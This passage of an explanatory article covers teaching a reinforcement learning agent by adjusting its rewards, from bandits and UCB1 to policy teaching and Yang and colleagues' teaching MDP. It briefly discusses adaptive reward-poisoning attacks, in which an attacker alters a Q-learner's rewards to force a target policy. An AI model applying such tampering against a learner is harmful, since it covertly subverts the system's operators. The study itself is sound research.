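# Teaching a partially observing reinforcement learning agent by adjusting its rewards

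## One party acts, another sees the whole system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that have brought the highest rewards. Usually the same people build the agent and write its reward, but sometimes the agent arrives with a reward of its own and somebody else cares about the larger system in which it acts. That second party, the principal, can see how the whole system is doing but cannot act in it. The principal can only add to or subtract from the agent's reward before the agent receives it. Yang, Shi and Shen (2023) formalized this problem in *Teaching Reinforcement Learning Agents via Reinforcement Learning*.

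The motivating example is a mobile phone network. A base station serves the phones in its coverage area, or cell, and several radio channels are available. In each time slot, every phone picks the channel that seems to give it the best connection, based on local conditions. The station is responsible for the whole cell and needs a channel that works for broadcasting across all of it. If every phone follows its own measurements, the network may carry less traffic and more packets may collide, but the station cannot choose channels for the phones.

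*Reward Teaching for Federated Multi-armed Bandits* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example and explains that reprogramming the phones is impractical because there are so many of them and the change would often involve hardware as well as software. But in both cellular and WiFi networks, the station already measures the quality of each connection and sends feedback to the phone, and it can alter that feedback. It can also alter the resources behind the feedback, for instance by granting more or less bandwidth for retransmissions, which makes the channel actually work better or worse for that phone. Either way, the phone's built-in protocol stays the same but learns from a different reward.

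In an invented example of this conflict, phone 1 gets an average quality of 0.9 on channel A and 0.7 on channel B. Two other phones get 0.3 each on A, and 0.8 and 0.6 on B. Shi and colleagues define the system's reward for a channel as the average over all phones, which is 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. Phone 1 will settle on A because its own measurements are higher there, but this gives the system 0.2 less reward in every time slot than B would.

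### The vocabulary of a single learner

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a rule for the reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, the state is a self-driving car's position and the action is a direction of travel; in the other, the state is a patient's health and the action is a choice of medicine. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent may be unsure what its action will do, but in an MDP it always knows which state it is in.

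The next few definitions use a toy example. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a corridor of four squares, with the goal on the third and two possible moves, east and west. We assume for now that moves always succeed, that stepping onto the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that nothing else gives any reward.

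A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state. "Go east from squares 1 and 2, go west from square 4" is a policy, and in this corridor it is the best one. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

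With $\gamma = 0.9$, square 2 has value 1, because the goal is one step away, and square 1 has value 0.9.

It is often handier to score a state and an action together. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Going east from square 2 scores 1; going west first and then turning round scores only 0.81. Q-learning is a method for estimating the scores of the best policy from experience alone. The agent keeps a table of estimates, and after each step it nudges one entry towards what it has just seen:

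$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ the state reached, and $\eta$ a step size. If the table starts with all zeros and $\eta = 0.5$, the entry for "square 2, east" rises to 0.5 the first time the agent steps from square 2 onto the goal. The next time it steps from square 1 to square 2, the entry for "square 1, east" rises to 0.225, although that step gave no reward. In this way, the goal's reward gradually raises the entries for squares farther away. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step size suitably, the table converges to the true scores. The agent needs only the rewards and states it receives, not a description of the environment, so a principal who changes $r$ changes the table.

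The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, which has a single state, so the agent only has to find the action with the highest average reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the name to slot machines, where a player has to find the best of several machines with unknown payout rates by pulling their arms. A phone choosing among channels of steady average quality faces the same problem. It must explore, because a channel that did badly in two tries may only have been unlucky, and exploit, because it wastes every time slot it spends on a bad channel.

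Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a rule for this that has since become a standard, UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound"). After trying each arm once, the agent always pulls the arm $k$ with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_k}}$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the average reward from that arm so far, $N_k$ the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $t$ the number of pulls overall. The square root is a bonus for ignorance. It shrinks as the agent samples an arm and creeps up again while the agent neglects it. Say that phone 1 has used channel A 90 times, averaging 0.9, and channel B 10 times, averaging 0.7. A scores about $0.90 + 0.32 = 1.22$ and B about $0.70 + 0.96 = 1.66$, so the phone tries B next, even though A has the better record.

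Regret measures what such exploration costs. It is the expected reward from always using the best arm minus the expected reward of the choices the agent makes. If channel A really is better by 0.2 and the phone has spent 10 slots on B, its regret is 2. Auer and colleagues proved that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, UCB1 keeps regret after $n$ pulls below

$$8 \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i > 0} \frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i} + \left(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_{j} \Delta_j$$

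where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm. For phone 1's two channels and 100,000 slots the bound comes to about 461. Picking a channel by coin toss would cost 10,000. Growth with the logarithm of $n$ is also the slowest that any generally sound rule can achieve, a result that Auer and colleagues credit to Lai and Robbins.

Regret depends on whose rewards are summed. Shi and colleagues define the principal's regret using the cell's average rewards instead of the phone's. Phone 1 has low regret when measured by its own rewards, but the better it learns, the more consistently it uses channel A. The cell's loss therefore approaches 0.2 per slot and continues for as long as the phone runs. A better learning rule in the phone would not help the cell.

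So far the agent has always known its state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the environment's state still governs what happens, but the agent receives only an observation that may fit several states. Murphy gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees what is in front of it, where the same view of a door could come from many different places. In the corridor used by Kaelbling and colleagues, a move goes the wrong way one time in ten, and the three empty squares look identical. An agent that reacts only to what it sees must therefore do the same thing in squares 2 and 4, even though the goal is east of square 2 and west of square 4.

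Memory helps because the agent can keep a belief state, a probability for each possible state, and update it after every move. If it starts out equally likely to be in any of the empty squares, goes east, and does not find the goal, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second unsuccessful step east, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent now has good reason to turn west, even though it has seen only blank squares. For all but small problems, though, computing exact beliefs and the best policy for them is intractable, as Murphy notes.

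### Who sees what

Yang and colleagues build their model on an ordinary MDP, which they call the raw MDP, with one change: each action produces two rewards instead of one. The individual-level reward $X$ is meant for the agent, and the system-level reward $Y$ is the one the principal wants to maximise. At each step, the agent sees the state and acts, and the environment produces $X$ and $Y$. The principal sees both rewards and replaces $X$ with an adjusted reward $\tilde X$. The agent then learns from $\tilde X$ as if it were the environment's own reward.

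| | State | Individual-level reward | System-level reward | Can act in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Sees it | Sees it only after adjustment | Does not see it | Yes |
| Principal | Sees it | Sees it as the environment produced it | Sees it | No; can only adjust the agent's reward |

Yang and colleagues call this a capability mismatch. The principal can observe everything the agent can, as well as the agent's choices. But the principal learns how an action affects the system only when the agent takes it. If phone 1 never tries channel B, the station never learns how phone 1's use of B would have affected the cell.

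The principal's complete view is an idealisation, even for the base station. Yang and colleagues point out that the station stands in one place and cannot observe its whole coverage area; any overview it has comes from pooling what many phones observe. Shi and colleagues build this limitation into their version, where a server plays the principal's role. The server observes each phone's choice and reward, and uses them to estimate the system's average reward, which it never observes directly.

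### A gap in goals and a gap in knowledge

An agent with a "partial view" may be unable to see the full state, or it may lack the system-level reward. The formal model in Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper is the second kind: it has no hidden state, and the agent observes the state directly but lacks the system-level reward. The paper's wording could lead a reader to expect a POMDP, because the abstract describes an agent that "often only has partial observations of the environment" and the phones in the paper's example observe only their own surroundings.

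That is a gap in goals. Phone 1 has all the information it needs for its own task, but that task differs from the station's. Telling it that B serves the cell better would change nothing, since the phone maximises its own connection. Making the reward for A lower than the reward for B would change its choice. Because the agent can see the state, it can carry out any policy that depends on the state, including the one the principal prefers, once the rewards favour that policy.

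When part of the state is hidden, the agent lacks knowledge, and information helps it more directly than a reward does. In the corridor with identical squares, the agent and principal may both want only to reach the goal, but an agent without memory still goes wrong. A higher reward for going east helps it in square 2 and hurts it in square 4. Telling it which square it is on would solve the problem at once, whereas a reward comes only after the action and can convey that at best indirectly. *PriPG-RL* (2026), a method in which a planner guides a learner, is a recent example of a model with this gap. Each party has its own map from the full state to what it observes, and the learner's map loses information whenever its observation has fewer dimensions than the state. Yang's agent and principal, by contrast, see the same state but differ over the reward.

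In a real phone network, each phone presumably acts to improve its own connection and also cannot measure interference on the far side of the cell. The theorems and experiments for the 2023 model address only the first problem, so they are not evidence that adjusted rewards can make up for a state the agent cannot see.

### What the model takes for granted

Yang and colleagues assume that the agent does not know the principal exists. The agent treats each adjusted reward as the environment's own, so they call the adjustment implicit. To keep this believable, they restrict the principal to rewards that the environment could have produced. Shi and colleagues likewise restrict it to rewards between 0 and 1, and stipulate that a phone cannot detect a change within that range. The stipulation is reasonable for a device with a fixed protocol. It looks weaker in their other example, a shopping platform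 that steers independent sellers by raising and lowering their bonuses, because a seller can compare this month's bonus with last month's and ask why it changed.

The agent pursues its own reward, which may conflict with the system's, but it does not choose actions to mislead the principal or to extract larger adjustments. Shi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that mobile devices are autonomous but not fully flexible.

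Finally, the agent keeps its own learning rule, which the principal does not know in the model of Yang and colleagues. One phone might run UCB1 and another a different algorithm, and the same cut in reward could turn one of them away from channel A within a few slots and leave the other there for hundreds. The principal also does not know in advance which behaviour would be best for the system. Each adjustment, from $X$ to $\tilde X$, incurs a penalty proportional to its size, $\alpha\,|X - \tilde X|$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. The principal therefore has to discover what to teach and how this particular learner responds, while being penalised for every change. Yang and colleagues handle this by treating the learner as part of the principal's environment.

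## Steering a learner to a chosen behaviour by changing its rewards

A principal who already knows the target behaviour must still decide which rewards to change, by how much and for how long, to get the agent to adopt it. Even with two arms and one learner, a poor choice can cost nearly eighty times as much as a good one.

### Two channels, 10,000 time slots

A phone runs UCB1 for 10,000 slots, choosing in each slot between channel A, which gives it a reward of 0.8, and channel B, which gives it 0.4. For simplicity, we assume the channels give exactly these rewards every time. Without adjustments, the phone would spend nearly all its time on A. The station's task is to steer it to B by changing its rewards. Every reward has to stay between 0 and 1, and the station's penalty for each change equals the size of that change.

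One option is to make A look worse by replacing its reward with 0, which costs 0.8 each time the phone uses A. To find the total, we need to know how often that happens. Because UCB1's bonus brings the phone back to any channel it neglects, the two channels' scores (average plus bonus) stay close together in the long run. We can therefore set them equal at the end of the run, where $2 \ln 10{,}000 \approx 18.4$:

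$$0 + \sqrt{\frac{18.4}{N_A}} = 0.4 + \sqrt{\frac{18.4}{N_B}}$$

The phone uses B in roughly 9,900 slots, so the last term is about 0.04. The left side must then be about 0.44, which gives $N_A \approx 94$. At 0.8 per use, the station's total cost is about 75. In round figures, that is 100 uses and a cost of 80.

The station could instead make B look better by raising its reward to 1, at a cost of 0.6 per use. Now the phone compares 0.8 with 1:

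$$0.8 + \sqrt{\frac{18.4}{N_A}} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{18.4}{N_B}}$$

The solution is $N_A \approx 310$ and $N_B \approx 9{,}690$, which gives the station a cost of about 5,800. Adjusting every slot would cost 6,000, so the cost could not exceed that. A cruder calculation that leaves out B's bonus still gives just over 5,700.

| Adjustment | Cost per use | Adjusted uses in 10,000 slots | Total cost, 10,000 slots | Total cost, 100,000 slots |
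|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lowered from 0.8 to 0 | 0.8 | 94 | 75 | 107 |
| A lowered from 0.8 to 0.3 | 0.5 | 877 | 438 | 866 |
| B raised from 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 | 9,690 | 5,800 | 59,700 |

The station adjusts a reward only when the phone uses the channel it has chosen to change. Lowering A's reward makes the phone avoid A, so the station soon has few adjustments to make. Raising B's reward makes the phone choose B, so the station must adjust the reward in almost every slot. A smaller cut to A requires more adjustment in total, because the phone needs many more tries to distinguish 0.3 from 0.4 than to distinguish 0 from 0.4.

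The same approach works with any number of arms, as long as the target arm's average reward is above 0. The principal sets the reward of every other arm to 0. By the bound that Auer and colleagues proved for UCB1, the agent then pulls each of those arms at most $8 \ln n / \mu_{\text{target}}^2 + 1 + \pi^2/3$ times in expectation, where $\mu_{\text{target}}$ is the average reward of the target arm. Multiplying by the cost per pull gives

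$$\text{total cost} \;\le\; \sum_{i \ne \text{target}} \mu_i \left( \frac{8 \ln n}{\mu_{\text{target}}^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3} \right)$$

For the phone this comes to 372, well above the 75 calculated directly, but it also grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so a logarithmic amount is enough.

For UCB1, logarithmic growth in the total adjustment is also necessary. The station cannot make A's average look lower than 0 or B's look higher than 1. Even at these limits, the phone would use A about 17 times in 10,000 slots, and this number grows with the logarithm of the running time. Unless the station also makes large changes to B's rewards, B's average looks like 0.4, so the station must bring A's apparent average below that by taking off at least 0.4 per use of A on average. This argument relies on the limits on rewards. If the station could give rewards far below 0, one large penalty would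 keep UCB1 away from A for a long time, and the total adjustment would grow more slowly than the logarithm.

An epsilon-greedy learner usually picks the arm with the best average so far, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an arm at random. No reward can prevent those random picks. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, their number grows logarithmically, and the station again has to take off at least 0.4 per use of A to keep A's average below B's. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.1, the phone tries A at random in about 500 of the 10,000 slots. The station then has to take off at least 200 in total, and this total grows in proportion to time.

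### The cheapest payments for a fixed policy

With more than one state, a reward in one state can change what the agent does several steps earlier. Policy teaching is the problem of inducing a policy in such an environment. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) presents a linear program for the case in which the principal has a particular policy in mind and knows the agent's own reward. A linear program is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear, and standard software solves large ones quickly.

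The program appears in full in an earlier workshop paper. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, attach rewards to states, write $R(s)$ for the agent's own reward in state $s$, and let the principal add an incentive $\Delta(s)$. With $\pi_T$ as the target policy, the principal solves

$$\min_{\Delta} \; V_\Delta(\text{start})$$

subject to

$$R_T(s) = R(s) + \Delta(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

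$$(P_{\pi_T} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1} R_T \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ other than the target action}$$

$$V_\Delta(s) = \Delta(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s, \pi_T(s), s')\, V_\Delta(s') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

$$V_\Delta(\text{start}) \le D_{\max}, \qquad \Delta(s) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of probabilities for moving between states when the agent takes action $a$, and $P_{\pi_T}$ is the same table for the target policy. $(I - \gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1} R_T$ gives the value of every state under the target policy once the incentives are in place. The second constraint therefore requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least $\varepsilon$ higher under the target action than under any other action. The current state's reward drops out because the agent receives it whichever action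 it takes. The remaining lines keep the expected discounted total of the incentives within the budget $D_{\max}$ and rule out punishments.

Consider a child who can walk from school either to the park, for a reward of 1.0, or home, for a reward of 0.6, after which the walk ends. The parents want the child to go home. With a margin of 0.01, they need to add 0.41 to the reward at home. The child collects this reward one step later, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the expected discounted value of the addition is about 0.37. If the budget is 0.3, the program has no solution, because the parents cannot add enough reward to make the child go home.

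A principal that can attach rewards only to states cannot induce some policies, however large the rewards. Zhang and Parkes give the example of two states in which the agent can stay or move to the other. For the agent to prefer staying in both, each state would have to be worth more than the other. Rewarding a particular action in a particular state removes this limit.

The agent in this model is a planner that knows how the environment works and computes the best policy for whatever rewards it faces, whereas the phone has to learn by trying. Zhang and Parkes defend this assumption as a description of where an agent's behaviour settles in the long run. Deterring a planner takes much less punishment. If the parents could make the park unpleasant, a child who planned ahead would never go there, and the parents would never have to carry out the threat. The phone has to use channel A 94 times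 before it learns to avoid it. Because policy teaching rules out punishments, its principal has to reward the target behaviour, as the station does when it raises B, and has to keep rewarding it for as long as the agent follows the policy.

The method also requires the agent to know which state it is in. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) extends the method to other changes, such as rearranging a website, and explicitly assumes that the agent perceives everything relevant to its decisions. The method therefore does not cover an agent without memory in the corridor with identical squares.

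One set of incentives can sometimes serve many agents. *Multiagent Policy Teaching* (Dufton and Larson, 2009) considers agents that share an environment but do not interact, like visitors to a website. For each state and action, the principal needs only the strictest of the agents' constraints, so the program stays the same size however many agents there are. If one child prefers the park by 0.4 and another by 0.9, an added reward of 0.91 at home brings both of them home, although it is more than the first needs. When no set of incentives within the principal's budget works for every agent, Dufton and Larson look for the largest group that the principal can teach.

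### Learning the agent's reward from its responses

Usually the parents would not know that the park is worth 1.0 to the child and home 0.6. They could ask, but Zhang and Parkes argue that an agent would struggle to put a number on every state and has no obligation to answer. Their method uses the agent's behaviour instead.

If the child goes to the park, the park must be worth at least as much to the child as home. More generally, every policy the principal observes yields a set of linear inequalities that the agent's reward must satisfy. Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. Any reasonable reward that fits the behaviour is enough for a machine that only has to copy an expert. A principal who offers incentives also needs to know the size of the reward because, as Zhang and Parkes point out, a five-dollar discount will not change which car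 somebody buys.

The principal therefore guesses a reward function that fits everything it has seen, computes incentives that would produce the target policy if the guess were right, and offers them to the agent. The search ends if the agent adopts the target policy. Otherwise, the guess was wrong, and the agent's new policy provides further inequalities that constrain the sum of its own reward and the offered incentives.

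Suppose the parents know only that the child's rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the child goes to the park. The park's advantage over home must then be between 0 and 2. The parents guess that it is 1 and offer 1.01 for going home. If the true advantage is 1.7, the child still goes to the park, and the parents learn that the advantage is at least 1.01. They then try 1.51, which fails, and about 1.77, which works. If the true advantage were 0.4, the child would go home after the first offer, though 0.41 would have been enough. Zhang and Parkes accept larger incentives than necessary here and look for any that work within the budget.

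With many states, the principal searches a space with one dimension per state. If it always guesses the centre of the region that remains, each failure removes at least $1/e$ of the volume, about 37%. This gives a limit on the number of rounds:

$$|S| \log_b \frac{R_{\max}}{\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1 - 1/e}, \quad \delta = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward the agent could have. For 20 states, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 330 rounds. Finding the exact centre is itself intractable, but averaging random points from the region gives a similar guarantee with high probability. Zhang and Parkes also propose a simpler rule that picks guesses far from the edges of the region. In a simulated advertising network, where an advertiser wanted a publisher to arrange its links in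 a certain way, they needed about 10 rounds on average for environments with up to 100 states.

The method assumes that the agent responds to each offer as if it were the last. A learner that understood the procedure, such as a child, could hold out for a larger offer. Zhang and Parkes report that a simple teaching rule still works on an agent that plans ahead, provided the agent is patient enough and the budget is large enough to induce the target behaviour.

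### Choosing what to teach on a limited budget

The linear program requires a single target policy, but often many policies serve a principal's goal to different degrees, and the principal has to work out which of them it can induce within its incentive budget. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, give the principal its own reward for each state and look for the incentives within that budget that lead to the policy with the highest total reward for the principal. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

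The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Suppose a principal has a budget of 10 and wants three favours worth 9, 7 and 7. The agent would lose 6, 5 and 5 by doing them, so the principal has to compensate it by those amounts. Compensating it for the most valuable favour leaves 4, which is not enough for another, while the other two favours fit within the budget and are worth 14 together. The best combination is easy to find with three favours, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional favour.

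Zhang and Parkes solve moderate cases with a mixed integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each state and action, a variable $X_{sa}$ is 1 if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it does not. Exactly one of these variables is 1 in each state. The agent's choices enter through

$$V(s) \ge Q(s,a), \qquad V(s) \le Q(s,a) + M(1 - X_{sa})$$

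for every state and action, where $M$ is a large constant. When $X_{sa} = 1$, the two constraints force $V(s) = Q(s,a)$, so $a$ has to be the agent's best action. When $X_{sa} = 0$, the second constraint has no effect. Similar pairs of constraints track the principal's value and the cost of the incentives for the same policy.

They tested the program on a grid in which a child walks home past a park. The budget was usually enough to get the child home after a stop at the park, but rarely enough to make the child skip the park. On a desktop computer of the time, a grid with 16 states took about 20 seconds and one with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. The running time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of states, though faster machines would shorten it. With five actions per state, a 20-state grid allows about 95 trillion policies. When the principal also had to infer the child's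 reward, the best guessing rule averaged fewer than 7 rounds over 10 random instances of each size.

Some kinds of environment allow more efficient methods. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, study a principal who offers bonuses for particular actions and whose budget must cover every bonus offered, even those the agent never collects. This problem is also NP-hard, and a tiny change in the bonuses can make a large difference to the principal by causing the agent to switch policies. The paper gives approximation algorithms for two types of environment where solving the problem exactly is still NP-hard.

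The easier type to picture is a deterministic process with a fixed number of steps, where each action has one certain result. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the bonus needed to get the agent to take a path equals the reward it gives up by leaving its favourite path. In one of their examples, the agent's favourite path gives it 8 and the principal 2. A second path gives the agent 7 and the principal 3.5, and a third gives the agent 6 and the principal 5. With a budget of 1, the principal can therefore get 3.5, but it would need a budget of 2 to get 5.

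Their algorithm works backwards, listing for each state the pairs of total rewards that the agent and principal could receive. It drops any pair that is no better than another for either party. To keep the lists short, it rounds rewards to multiples of a small number $\varepsilon$. For a process of $H$ steps, rounding can reduce the principal's reward by up to $H\varepsilon$ and require up to $H\varepsilon$ of extra budget. With five steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each of these limits is 0.05. In simulations on 10,000 random five-step environments, the results approached those of an exhaustive search as $\varepsilon$ shrank. The agent's and principal's rewards were independent random numbers, so the simulations test the algorithm but give little evidence of how much bonuses would achieve in a real conflict.

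Ben-Porat and colleagues also treat stochastic trees, in which chance helps decide the next state but each state can be reached from only one other. Here the principal has to divide its budget between branches before knowing which one the agent will reach, which brings back the knapsack problem. An efficient approximation is possible because the smallest bonuses that induce a given behaviour leave the agent exactly as well off as it would have been without them. The bonus needed to change an action therefore does not depend on the bonuses further along the tree, and the algorithm can work from the leaves back to the root. If the principal can exceed its budget by a small fraction $\alpha$, the algorithm matches the best result possible with the original budget, and its running time grows with the cube of $|S|/\alpha$. The agent is indifferent under these bonuses and has to break ties in the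 principal's favour, so in practice the principal would add a little to each bonus.

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal who forbids some actions in some states, accepts any policy that avoids them, and wants the agent to do well under the original rewards. The principal can raise or lower any reward, with a penalty equal to the Euclidean distance between the old and new reward functions.

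Accepting more policies does not necessarily make the task easier, because the principal has to find one it can induce at low cost, and the number of acceptable policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximating the best solution is hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a cost within a factor close to the square root of the number of state-action pairs. An earlier model, in which the principal forces one target policy and every policy visits every state, can be solved efficiently.

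The difficulty disappears if the agent's actions do not affect which state comes next, because the principal can then treat each state separately. Suppose a state has a forbidden action worth 0.8 and an allowed one worth 0.4. The smallest sufficient change moves both rewards to about 0.6, with the allowed action slightly ahead. Its size is about 0.28, compared with 0.4 for moving only one reward. Banihashem and colleagues count the change to each entry in the reward function once, however often the agent collects that reward. The station in the bandit example, by contrast, would lose heavily by changing both rewards, since it would pay to raise B in nearly every slot.

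One proposed method for the general problem is a local search that starts from the best allowed policy and looks for nearby policies that need smaller changes in rewards. In a small grid world, the agent's original rewards favour walking on grass that the principal wants to protect. The search led the agent to a different goal, where it earned less but needed a smaller change in rewards. On a score combining the size of the reward change and the lost performance, where lower is better, this policy scored 7.92 and the best allowed policy 9.46. In a second grid, the search reduced the score from 14.96 to 3.82, and in a third it found no improvement.

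The same mathematics describes hostile reward tampering, in which an attacker chooses the target.

### How many steps a Q-learner needs

In policy teaching, the agent computes its new policy immediately, but a Q-learner has to visit a state and try actions there before a reward can change its behaviour. In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2021) calculated how many steps a teacher needs in the worst case to bring a Q-learner to a target policy. They compared teachers with different powers over an environment of $S$ states and $A$ actions.

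| What the teacher controls | Steps needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Rewards, states and the agent's actions | $S$ |
| Rewards and states | $S(A-1)$ |
| Rewards, and which of the possible next states occurs | order of $SAH\left(\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{D}$ |
| Rewards only | order of $SAH\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\min}}\right)^{D}$ |

$H$ is the length of an episode, $\varepsilon$ the agent's exploration rate, $D$ the number of steps to the state that is hardest to reach, and $p_{\min}$ the smallest probability of any possible transition.

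A teacher who controls the agent's states, actions and rewards can place it in each state once, make it take the target action, and give a reward large enough to raise that action's Q-value above the others. If the agent chooses its own actions, the target action may start with the lowest Q-value in a state. The teacher then has to wait for the agent to try each of the other $A - 1$ actions and punish it each time. For 20 states and five actions, the worst case rises from 20 steps to 80.

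The principal in the phone network controls only rewards, and its agent also has to reach each state before it can learn anything there. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with an environment in which a long chain of states branches into other states at its end. One wrong move in the chain leaves the agent stuck until the episode ends, and the agent has to pass through the whole chain again for every lesson in the states beyond it. With $D = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, exploration multiplies the number of steps by about 3. If the least likely transition has a probability of 0.5 and the teacher cannot influence it, the factor in the bound becomes about 2,900. The teacher therefore also has to reward the agent for moving towards the states where it still has something to learn.

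These figures assume that the teacher reads the agent's Q-table at every step, knows the exact learning rule, and can give any number as a reward. Under these assumptions, a two-armed bandit needs only one step, because a single sufficiently bad reward lowers the unwanted arm's Q-value below the other arm's.

The count also stops once the agent has the target policy, because Zhang and colleagues then end training and fix the policy. A phone, however, keeps learning. If the station stopped adjusting the reward for channel A after 10,000 slots, the phone would try A again within several hundred slots and receive a reward of 0.8. A's score would then rise above B's, and the phone would stay on A.

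## Treating the learning agent as part of the principal's environment

The teachers in the previous section know which policy they want, or at least how much they value each state. A base station has to learn this from the actions the phones try, and it does not know how a phone's rewards affect its choices.

Yang and colleagues address both gaps by giving the station its own reinforcement learning problem. The station's actions are the changes it makes to a phone's rewards, and its environment includes the phone, the channels and the interference on them. The station can then learn to teach much as the phone learns to pick channels, by trial and error.

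Parts of this idea are older. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996) considered a reinforcement learner that a system's designer cannot control, and proposed influencing it through what the paper called embedded teaching. A closer forerunner is *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which an attacker alters the rewards from the environment before they reach a Q-learner. Yang and colleagues say that paper briefly discusses using reinforcement learning to choose the alterations. But the attacker knows how the environment works and which algorithm the learner runs, sees the learner's Q-table at every step, and has a target policy. Yang's principal has none of these, which makes its problem far larger.

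### Two decision processes, one inside the other

In the raw MDP, each episode lasts $F$ steps. At each step the agent takes an action $k$ in state $e$, and the probabilities of the next state and of the two rewards, $X$ and $Y$, depend only on $e$, $k$ and the step within the episode. The agent goes through $G$ episodes, and what it learns in one carries over to the next.

The principal's own decision process, the teaching MDP, contains the raw MDP and the agent together.

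| | Raw MDP | Teaching MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agent | The principal |
| Length of an episode | $F$ steps | $U = FG$ steps, the agent's whole learning life |
| State | $e$, for instance a position in a grid | The agent's history so far, plus the latest events in the raw MDP |
| Action | $k$, for instance a channel | $a$, the amount the principal adds to the agent's reward |
| Reward | $X$, which reaches the agent as $\tilde X = X + a$ | $Y - \alpha \lvert a \rvert$ |

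With 20 steps per raw episode and 500 raw episodes, a single teaching episode has 10,000 steps, and step 7 of the third raw episode is step 47 of the teaching episode. The principal needs this longer horizon because the environment resets after each raw episode but the agent keeps its estimates. A correction late in one raw episode may help only in the next. If the principal added up its rewards separately for each raw episode, it would count the loss from making that correction but not the benefit.

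The state at step $u$ of the teaching MDP is

$$s_u = \bigl(\tilde H_u,\; e_u,\; k_u,\; X_u,\; Y_u,\; e_{u+1}\bigr), \qquad \tilde H_u = \{(e_\tau, k_\tau, \tilde X_\tau) : \tau < u\}$$

The last five entries describe what has just happened in the raw MDP, including the environment's next state. The agent's history, $\tilde H_u$, contains every state it has been in, every action it took there and every reward it perceived. These are the adjusted rewards, because the agent never sees the original ones and so the original ones cannot influence what it does.

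The state needs a history because the latest slot alone doesn't determine how a phone will respond to an adjustment. Suppose two phones have both just used channel A and measured a quality of 0.9. One has tried channel B fifty times and has a stable estimate of its quality, while the other has tried B once and got an unusually low measurement. The same cut in the reward for A may send the first phone to B and leave the second on A. A state that recorded only the latest slot would be identical for both phones, so the process would no longer be Markov. With the full history in the state, the construction works for any learning rule, because a learner's computations depend only on its own experience and possibly some random draws. The attacker in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* doesn't need a history because it sees the Q-table, and the current table, state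 and step size already determine how a Q-learner will choose and update.

The principal's action is the adjustment $a_u = \tilde X_u - X_u$. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the environment has just produced 0.9, the principal can choose any adjustment from $-0.9$ to $+0.1$. Yang and colleagues also restrict the principal to a finite set of $A$ adjustments, arguing that real rewards often come in discrete levels.

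Next comes the rule for moving from one state to the next. Leaving out the subscripts that allow each part to vary from step to step, it is

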